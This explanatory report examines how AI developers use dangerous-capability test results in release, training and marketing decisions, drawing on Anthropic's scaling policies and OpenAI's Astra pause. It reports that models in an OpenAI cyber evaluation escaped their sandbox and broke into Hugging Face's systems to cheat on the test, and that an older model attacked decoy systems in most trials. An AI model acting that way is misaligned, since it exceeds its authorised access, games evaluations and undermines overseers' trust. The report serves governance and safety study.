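# How AI developers reuse dangerous-capability test results in release, scaling and marketing decisions

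## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and who uses the result?

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable ("frontier") models run these tests before releasing a model, and often during training and after release. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on how they test for severe risks and what precautions they take, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that also tests models. METR found that the policies most commonly cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

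Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a release needs and whether to develop a stronger model. They also use them to tell customers and investors what a model can do, so the same high score can delay a release and help sell the product.

### Capabilities, benchmarks and behaviour

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts a model's skill as dangerous if it materially weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. Evaluators therefore have to name the harmful outcome, the person or group who wants it, and the obstacle the model might remove. A model that explains uranium enrichment well brings an ordinary person hardly any closer to a nuclear weapon, because that person still has no centrifuges. The same explanation might be more useful to a state that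 already has reactors and trained engineers.

An evaluation differs from a benchmark, which is a standard test for comparing AI systems. According to Grey and Segerie (2025) in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of the field, evaluators start with what could go wrong and then look for tasks that would reveal it, while benchmark designers tend to start with what is easy to measure. Benchmarks also usually record how a model performs as is, but people who test for dangerous capabilities want to know the most it can do. The line is blurry in practice because an evaluation often includes benchmarks, and Grey and Segerie accept that a thorough enough benchmark might count as an evaluation by itself.

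A capability evaluation also differs from a propensity or alignment evaluation, which tests how a model tends to behave. A model that can write malicious code on request but never does so unprompted has the dangerous capability without the tendency. A developer needs to know both facts, because criminals will ask for such code.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The break-in was strong evidence of hacking ability, and also evidence that the models would do things their operators had not intended.

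### The steps of an evaluation

Anthropic's biology and chemistry tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 make a convenient example, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model covers every step.

An evaluation begins with a written threat scenario. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. In CB-1, someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, gets significant help from the model to produce and deploy a known type of weapon. In CB-2, a well-funded team uses the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

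Nobody can stage either scenario, so evaluators design tasks that stand in for parts of it. The cheapest kind is a question set. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of multiple-choice questions about virology, some of which include images. Grey and Segerie report that another set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 questions limited to background knowledge so that the test itself would not leak anything sensitive. This limit makes the test a less direct measure of the threat, because a model may know the background and still be useless to an attacker.

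Agent tasks come closer to real-world use because the model has to work through many steps, often with software tools. In cybersecurity, a task may involve finding a flaw in a program and then exploiting it. In biology, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long tasks on planning the whole process of acquiring a pathogen.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then rate the help they get. Anthropic's reviewers scored "uplift", the extra help a model gives, on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, and a 4 meant the kind of rare insights only a world-leading expert could offer.

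In an uplift trial, researchers give one group of people access to a model and another group only ordinary resources, such as the internet, then compare how well each group does. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. But a trial in a physical laboratory, with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. People who can write a protocol may not be able to carry it out. The laboratory result is also more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about models released since.

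Evaluators then choose which version of the model to test. Developers save "snapshots" at several points in training and may also keep a "helpful-only" version that lacks the safeguards against harmful requests. A model that refuses a question gets the same mark as one that does not know the answer. For this reason, Anthropic took many of its red-teaming and CB-1 scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It ran its automated CB-2 tests on the final model. Even the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believes this did not much affect its conclusions.

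Evaluators next try to get the model's best performance through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. This is called elicitation, and it can change a result greatly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. Researchers in a later project, Naptime, built better supporting software around the same model, which then exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

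A model that succeeds at a test task has the capability being tested, but a model that fails may also have it if the evaluators did not try hard enough to draw it out. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. They allow that misuse by people is more tractable, because the evaluators need only be better than the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. Access to a version without safeguards gives evaluators an advantage, which they lose if someone steals the model. Developers may not always make this effort. In the public history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations in the policy's first year left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

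Then the evaluators score the results. Mythos 5.1 got 0.58 on the virology questions, where human experts averaged 0.221. On the two long tasks it got 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. The human ratings varied more. Biologists gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a zero.

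Small gaps between such scores mean little. Two older models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, changed places when Anthropic updated its version of the virology test. Opus 5 had led by 0.59 to 0.56, but trailed by 0.55 to 0.59 after the update. Anthropic plans to drop another test, on evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, because it doubts that a good score means a design would work in a laboratory.

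The developer then compares the scores with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it has said it will strengthen its safeguards or make a new decision. Developers set these thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to precautions. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, these voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

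Developers rarely define a threshold as a number. METR identifies xAI and Magic as the two companies that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds describe what people could accomplish with a model, and no formula determines whether a score of 0.58 on a virology test meets either one.

Someone therefore has to make a written judgement. Anthropic states in the summary of its system card that Mythos 5.1 has the CB-1 capability. It is more guarded in the detailed section, where it writes that the results support the view that the model "may cross" the threshold and that full confidence is difficult. It applies the corresponding safeguards as a precaution, so the practical outcome is the same under either wording.

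Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 does not reach the CB-2 threshold because it rarely produces new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement, and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Some of the evidence contradicted this conclusion. In a planning exercise about a hypothetical crop disease, teams of biologists had help from the model and from specialists in using it, and graders could not reliably tell which teams included plant-disease experts. Despite its decision, Anthropic restricted access to some advanced biology uses. Another company could have declared the threshold crossed on the same evidence. Anthropic had similar difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research, writing in February 2026 that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

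### Three uses of one result

Most of what outsiders know about these results comes from two kinds of document that developers publish. A system card, also called a model card, is published with a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report covers the whole company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months that assesses the catastrophic risk from its models after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic introduced this requirement in version 3 of the policy, in February 2026.

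The two documents share some of their evidence, as do the decisions behind them. The table lists the three uses, with Anthropic as the example where a named person decides.

| Use | Who decides | Question at stake | What a high score leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy | What safeguards does this model need, and who may use it? | Stronger safeguards, access for vetted users only, or no general release |
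| Scaling | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Are the precautions good enough to go on to a more capable model? | More security and monitoring, a fresh decision, possibly a delay |
| Marketing | Management chooses what to publish; customers and investors choose how to respond | What can this model do that earlier or rival models cannot? | A selling point |

Gating means making a model's release or internal use depend on test results and safeguards. A scaling decision is whether to start, continue, delay or stop training a more capable model. Under the RSP, the same two officers make the final decision on both gating and scaling, using the same risk assessment. Marketing use is less clearly defined, because customers as well as regulators can read a system card.

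A developer can also use a result after the decision that first required it. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a large increase in its capabilities, and announced that it would use the findings to inform the release of later models. By November the company was selling successors to the public. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's launch post for two versions of one model, gives cybersecurity its own heading between coding and science. It also says that the company can offer Fable to everyone because of strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

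In this report, "reuse" means applying one evaluation result to more than one kind of decision. The word is clearer than "dual use", which usually refers to technology with both civilian and military uses, and which AI developers extend to any knowledge that can help or harm. Anthropic, for instance, calls biology and cybersecurity dual-use domains.

People who want to know how much a developer invests in safety may ask for its safety headcount, the number or share of its staff who work on safety. It is unclear whether that figure should include all, some or none of the evaluation team, the staff who design, run and interpret dangerous-capability evaluations. The team's results help determine which safeguards a model gets, but the company also uses them to plan its next model and in what it tells customers.

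## How does a result decide whether and how a model is released?

Most safety frameworks use if-then rules. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. A developer can therefore defend a release by arguing that the model cannot do the dangerous thing well enough to matter (an inability argument) or that, even if it can, filters, access rules and security will stop people from using it to do harm (a safeguards argument).

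Developers rely mostly on test scores when they make an inability argument. In a safeguards argument, they use the scores mainly to determine which protections the model needs, and then have to show that those protections work.

### Why inability arguments wear out

Most tests measure a skill that an attacker would need but that would not be enough by itself. For example, someone making a biological weapon has to work out why experiments fail, but also has to obtain materials, grow the agent and spread it. If a model is very bad at explaining failed experiments, its developer has a decent reason to think it would not enable an amateur to complete all these steps, whereas a model that excels at it makes one step easier and may leave the others as hard as before. A low score is therefore more reassuring than a high score is alarming, provided the evaluators tried hard to bring out the model's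 best performance.

This reasoning stops helping once models pass nearly every test. Evaluators call a test saturated when models score so close to the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. Anthropic described this problem in February 2026, when it introduced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

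More realistic tests take many months, and Anthropic has to make release decisions in weeks. The company supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report for cybersecurity specialists, notes that, as in biology, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research had saturated. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before.

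### Anthropic's rules up to 2025

The first RSP, from September 2023, tied levels of ability to "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs). ASL-2 was the basic set of safeguards, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for more capable models. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what such models would be like. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

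Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, required the company to make a written case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of naming particular tests in advance. Anthropic explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or raise alarms too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Those are good reasons, but outsiders can check a score against a cutoff set in advance much more easily than they can check a written case.

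The same revision dropped a numerical safety margin. The first policy required Anthropic to leave a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and a model that might be dangerous. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It relied on rough estimates instead.

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. In one of its trials, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold, but it said it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models, and was applying the safeguards as a precaution.

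In practice, the main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI models that read users' requests and the model's answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. Around these, Anthropic had planned three other layers:

- access controls, which let vetted users do more than the general public
- slower monitoring of conversations after they have taken place
- a rapid response to "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards

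Anthropic also had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It had narrowed this requirement eight days before launching Opus 4, when version 2.2 of its policy removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Earlier versions had excluded only insiders working for a state with advanced capabilities. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using a jailbreak, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. The argument is plausible, but the timing shows that when safeguards have to match a model's capabilities, a developer can adjust the required safeguards as well as the model.

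Anthropic still put Opus 4 on general sale, but the test results changed the terms of its release. The company later judged that it had added the safeguards at a reasonable cost.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it four times by July. The table lists the changes that matter most for releases. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, named in the table, is an independent body that can appoint members of Anthropic's board.

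| Version | In force from | Changes that bear on releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First AI Safety Levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A written case replaces tests named in advance |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes of moderate means; AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Company plans separated from advice to the whole industry; risk reports introduced |
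| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Automated research threshold revised again; risk reports may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication |

Version 3.4 seems to be the latest. Cotra (2026) still described it as the latest on 6 November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

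The largest change in Version 3 is what happens when a model crosses a threshold. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks every frontier developer should adopt. If a model can help amateurs make known weapons, Anthropic will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. If a model can replace the rare experts needed to make new weapons, Anthropic will extend those protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon.

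The recommendation for the industry at that second threshold is much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model or cause a catastrophe by stealing it. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to this alone, because if a careful company stopped by itself, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For the same reason, it dropped its earlier promise to pause, which matters more for training than for release.

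Crossing a threshold therefore no longer blocks a model's release until the right safeguards exist. When a model crosses one, Anthropic must carry out its own plan. In its next risk report, it must also discuss whether it meets the stricter standard, alongside its usual case that the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Anthropic does not publish a risk report with every model, so it often has to rely on the system card when it releases a new model. It must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. If a model is used only inside the company, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research.

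Anthropic's own experts write each risk report and collect criticism from colleagues before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make their decision. The board and the Trust hear about the decision afterwards, and have to approve it only if it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create the same danger.

An outside review is compulsory when a report covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be over the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot assess the conclusion. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The weakness is that this check on Anthropic's judgement about the threshold is compulsory only if Anthropic judges that the model is over it. The Trust can still ask for a review, but Mowshowitz wrote in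 *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report, and thought it should next time.

Regardless of the threshold, at least 200 employees must also see the complete report, and about once a year an outside firm or group examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures. The outside review does not cover whether the decisions were right.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind do it

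The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, with two thresholds for each area, "High" and "Critical". A model with "High" capability could make an existing route to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open a new route, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

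The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls the thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company also sets early-warning lines below them to give itself time to prepare before a model becomes dangerous. Once a model reaches a critical level, staff write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body within the company reviews the safety case before an external launch.

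All three developers leave the final decision to people inside the company, and all take competitors' actions into account. For example, OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its own protections stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have formal cybersecurity thresholds, while none of the four thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns cyberattacks. Yet cybersecurity results have had a large effect on Anthropic's releases. In September 2026 it released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, for vetted users. The model was better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave Fable's filters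 a wider safety margin and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. However, it let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which the previous Fable had not allowed.

Anthropic used the scores to help decide how tightly to set a filter, though no threshold required it to. This response is more gradual than the if-then rules imply. It is also harder to hold the company to, because Anthropic never said in advance how much a given score should tighten the filter.

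### What the August 2026 risk report concluded

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of 14 August 2026 covered its models up to 15 July. Anthropic already treated its strongest models as able to help amateurs with known chemical and biological weapons, so it could not argue that they lacked this ability and had to show that its safeguards worked. For novel weapons, it could still argue that the models were not good enough to replace a leading specialist.

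Anthropic rated none of the risks above "low", but one safeguard, the biological classifiers it introduced with Opus 4 in May 2025, did not run on traffic from its contractors until April 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. Anthropic did not notice for eleven months. After disclosing the gap, it also raised its earlier rating of the risk from known weapons.

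The gap was less dangerous than the same failure would have been on Anthropic's public products, because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public. It was still a serious failure for the safeguards argument. Anthropic's evaluators had identified a possible danger and the company had chosen a suitable filter, but the filter did not run on 133 million conversations. Catching this required checking that the filter was switched on, which even a better capability test would not have done.

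The most detailed outside criticism concerns another part of Anthropic's risk reports, on automated AI research. METR (2026) found that this section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. METR had much better access for the August report, including a private version and other internal data. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

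The disagreement matters because, even when the risk is low, the threshold is one of the two conditions for a compulsory outside review. It is also hard to apply. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. The July revision clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. For example, if AI tripled the output of a company's researchers just as its supply of new chips ran out, the pace of progress might stay the same, and the model would remain below the threshold.

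Anthropic defended this choice by saying that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a level trend may well stay level. It also acknowledged that the idea had been hard to put into practice.

Cotra wrote that Anthropic had told prospective investors, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She read METR's evidence as showing that the company had already met it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that the company still did not count the threshold as crossed. By 10 November Anthropic had changed the wording in the filing to "has met", according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Techkoll, a Swedish site that uses AI to write its articles, took this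 detail from another organisation's account, so the exact date may be wrong.

Outsiders cannot easily tell who was right. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which may be true. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

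### Does the score support the decision?

Anthropic's biology results for Mythos 5.2 show how loose the connection between a test result and a release decision can be. In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to work with the model on a scientific problem, such as one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise, and 14 of 16 in another about rare-earth metals, said they could not have finished in time without Mythos.

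Anthropic concluded that the model remained below the threshold for novel weapons, although it seemed to give the sort of help that threshold is about. Fifteen eight-hour working days is 120 hours, seven and a half times what the teams had. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept making subtle errors of judgement, such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and overrating how new its ideas were.

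Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed the answer. There does not seem to be one, because the threshold describes an outcome and sets no number. He describes the process as collecting a lot of data and then going by feel, which he thinks usually leads to good decisions. He worries that because models improve a little with each release, evaluators might never see a jump large enough to make them stop.

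In an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR said that, to its knowledge, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8. It urged the company to develop new tests with outside groups, run more exercises with human participants, and commission independent risk assessments. If a company keeps the same tests while its models improve, the tests will saturate and the company will depend increasingly on expert opinion.

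These complaints predate the 2026 models. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He wrote that the companies often reported strong scores in biology or hacking and then concluded that the model was not too dangerous, without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. He also argued that they did too little to draw out their models' best performance and published too little for outsiders to judge how much this mattered.

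That month, the research group Epoch AI examined the kinds of test the companies used in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* It found that the publicly described benchmarks saturated quickly and left out much of the difficulty of real laboratory work. A high score is therefore weak evidence of danger and, for the same reason, useless as evidence of safety.

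Stein-Perlman mainly fears that companies dismiss high scores too easily. Epoch AI's finding gives companies some grounds for doing so, since a model can answer biology questions very well and still be of limited help in the lab. But a company that relies on this defence should say which practical steps the model cannot help with and how it knows. Anthropic now does some of this. It cites Mythos 5.2's poor judgement and low feasibility scores, which is a real argument even though Anthropic never named a passing mark.

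Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that the science of evaluation is not developed enough to give definitive answers, and said that it applies safeguards as a precaution when it is unsure. OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as "High" capability and switched on the matching safeguards.

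Precaution makes sense when safeguards are cheap. A filter that blocks a few biology questions costs a company little, so the company hardly needs to know whether its model has crossed the threshold. Precaution is less useful at higher thresholds, where safeguards may be expensive or may not exist yet. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found the highest of RAND's security levels, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, to be currently impossible to reach. A company facing that requirement has a strong incentive to conclude that its model falls just below the threshold.

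Anthropic's treatment of its two weapons thresholds fits this pattern. It was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold and acted as if it had. It was also unsure whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the higher one, but decided that the model had not. The evidence may have been weaker in the second case, and Anthropic still restricted some uses. But it reached opposite formal conclusions when it was unsure, and there is no published rule for when uncertainty should lead to one conclusion or the other.

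### How often has a result changed a release?

In the known cases, test results have usually changed the conditions of a release. Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent were both released to the public with extra protections, and Anthropic has since regularly released restricted and less restricted versions of the same model. According to Anthropic's launch post for the 5.2 models, organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version. Nobody can say exactly how often results affect a release, because developers announce the safeguards they chose but rarely say what they would have done had the scores been lower.

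Results have kept a model from general release much less often. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. The August risk report also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company had no plans to release. Developers can have commercial reasons for not releasing a model, so Model 2 is not good evidence that a test result stopped a release.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the pause in an essay. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's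 safeguards and on how the developer tests them. On that view, a company that can no longer argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability can release models only as fast as it can improve its filters.

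## How do results affect the decision to build a stronger model?

A developer deciding whether to build a stronger model cannot test that model yet, so it has to judge the dangers from tests of earlier ones. Anthropic's early policy therefore set intervals for testing. From October 2024 the company had to run a full round of tests whenever "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods, had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. The six-month interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this led its teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality.

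A test result can lead the developer to stop or slow down, support a conclusion that continuing is acceptable, or show researchers what to improve in the next model. Developers have published examples of stopping and of continuing, but they have disclosed very little about how results guide research.

### Results that stop training

The clearest public case of a developer pausing work over test results comes from OpenAI. In early August 2026, its internal tests of an upcoming model, Astra, showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity. By 7 August, the company had concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. A model can reach that threshold by, for example, finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical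 cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

This was a partial stop, since staff could keep training and testing Astra wherever the new isolation and monitoring were in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that eleven days later a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold and the company was moving safety and alignment work to the secure systems first.

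OpenAI also made two larger cuts, whose causes are harder to separate. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. At the time, OpenAI attributed the slowdown both to Astra's test results and to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later tied the two-week pause to the break-in. It attributed the longer hold to a need for safer training environments, which could have arisen from either the test results or the break-in.

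The two-week pause resulted from the models' break-in during a capability evaluation, not from their scores on it.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Crossing the threshold had made development slower and more expensive but had not ended it. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. There seems to be no public case of a developer cancelling a stronger model altogether because of a test score.

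### Results that support going on

Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to explain how the company decided whether to continue development given the risks.

Anthropic's August 2026 report covered Model 2, an internal model that the company had no plans to release. Anthropic described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, longer autonomous tasks and generating data. Anthropic did not broadly slow its development, even though its best tests had saturated and it was less confident in its assessment than before.

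The company decided to continue, as it had six months earlier, even though the same tests could no longer detect progress and so supported that decision less strongly. The policy calls for an overall judgement about risks and benefits and does not require the company to stop if its confidence falls below a set level.

Whether a result meets a threshold can also depend on how the threshold is worded. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" capable attackers. In May, the company changed it to AI that could stand in for scarce human experts. The Next Web reported that, according to the August risk report, Anthropic's models might give such attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. They might not have met the old one either, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also specified weapons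 that could do far more damage than COVID-19. But an outsider who compared the August finding with the February policy could reasonably have expected the models to meet the threshold.

### Results that guide research

A test that shows what a model can do also shows what it does badly, and some tests would be easy to turn into training tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, explains that reinforcement learning has improved coding and mathematics in particular because a computer can check the answers. An automatically scored hacking test works the same way as such a training task, in that the model makes an attempt and a program scores it. A researcher who wanted a model that was better at hacking, or at programming in general, could look at the failures and write more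 tasks like the ones the model failed.

No public case shows a developer using a dangerous-capability result to decide whether to build a stronger model. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's statement to Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Presumably it does this partly to find out which training choices work. Anthropic did not say whether the evaluations included dangerous-capability tests.

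Developers are more open about using tests of behaviour to improve safety. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built tests containing decoys to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests with its usual safeguards off. Astra, which OpenAI had trained with particular attention to staying within its authority, never did. OpenAI has said it uses lessons from such tests in later training.

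Training a model on a test's tasks, even by accident, makes the test less informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI was concerned that some of the material had been in the model's training data, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws disclosed more recently.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained the best-known promise to stop development in response to test results. Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. Mowshowitz quotes the commitment in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long critique of the later change to the policy.

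The second version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that one more dangerous model would then add little risk. If it lowered its requirements, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

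Version 3 replaced the general promise with three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
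| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall precautions, and delay until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

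None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, and no result on biological weapons, however alarming, triggers a promise to delay. Anthropic accepts that it often won't have enough information to know whether a situation in the table applies. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in other circumstances too. The current version says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but leaves the decision to its leaders' judgement.

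Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if one company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new version, adds that developers know too little about future risks to choose binding commitments well, and may regret them later. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee, says that the company misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026 and is looking for the commitments that can achieve the most in the actual environment.

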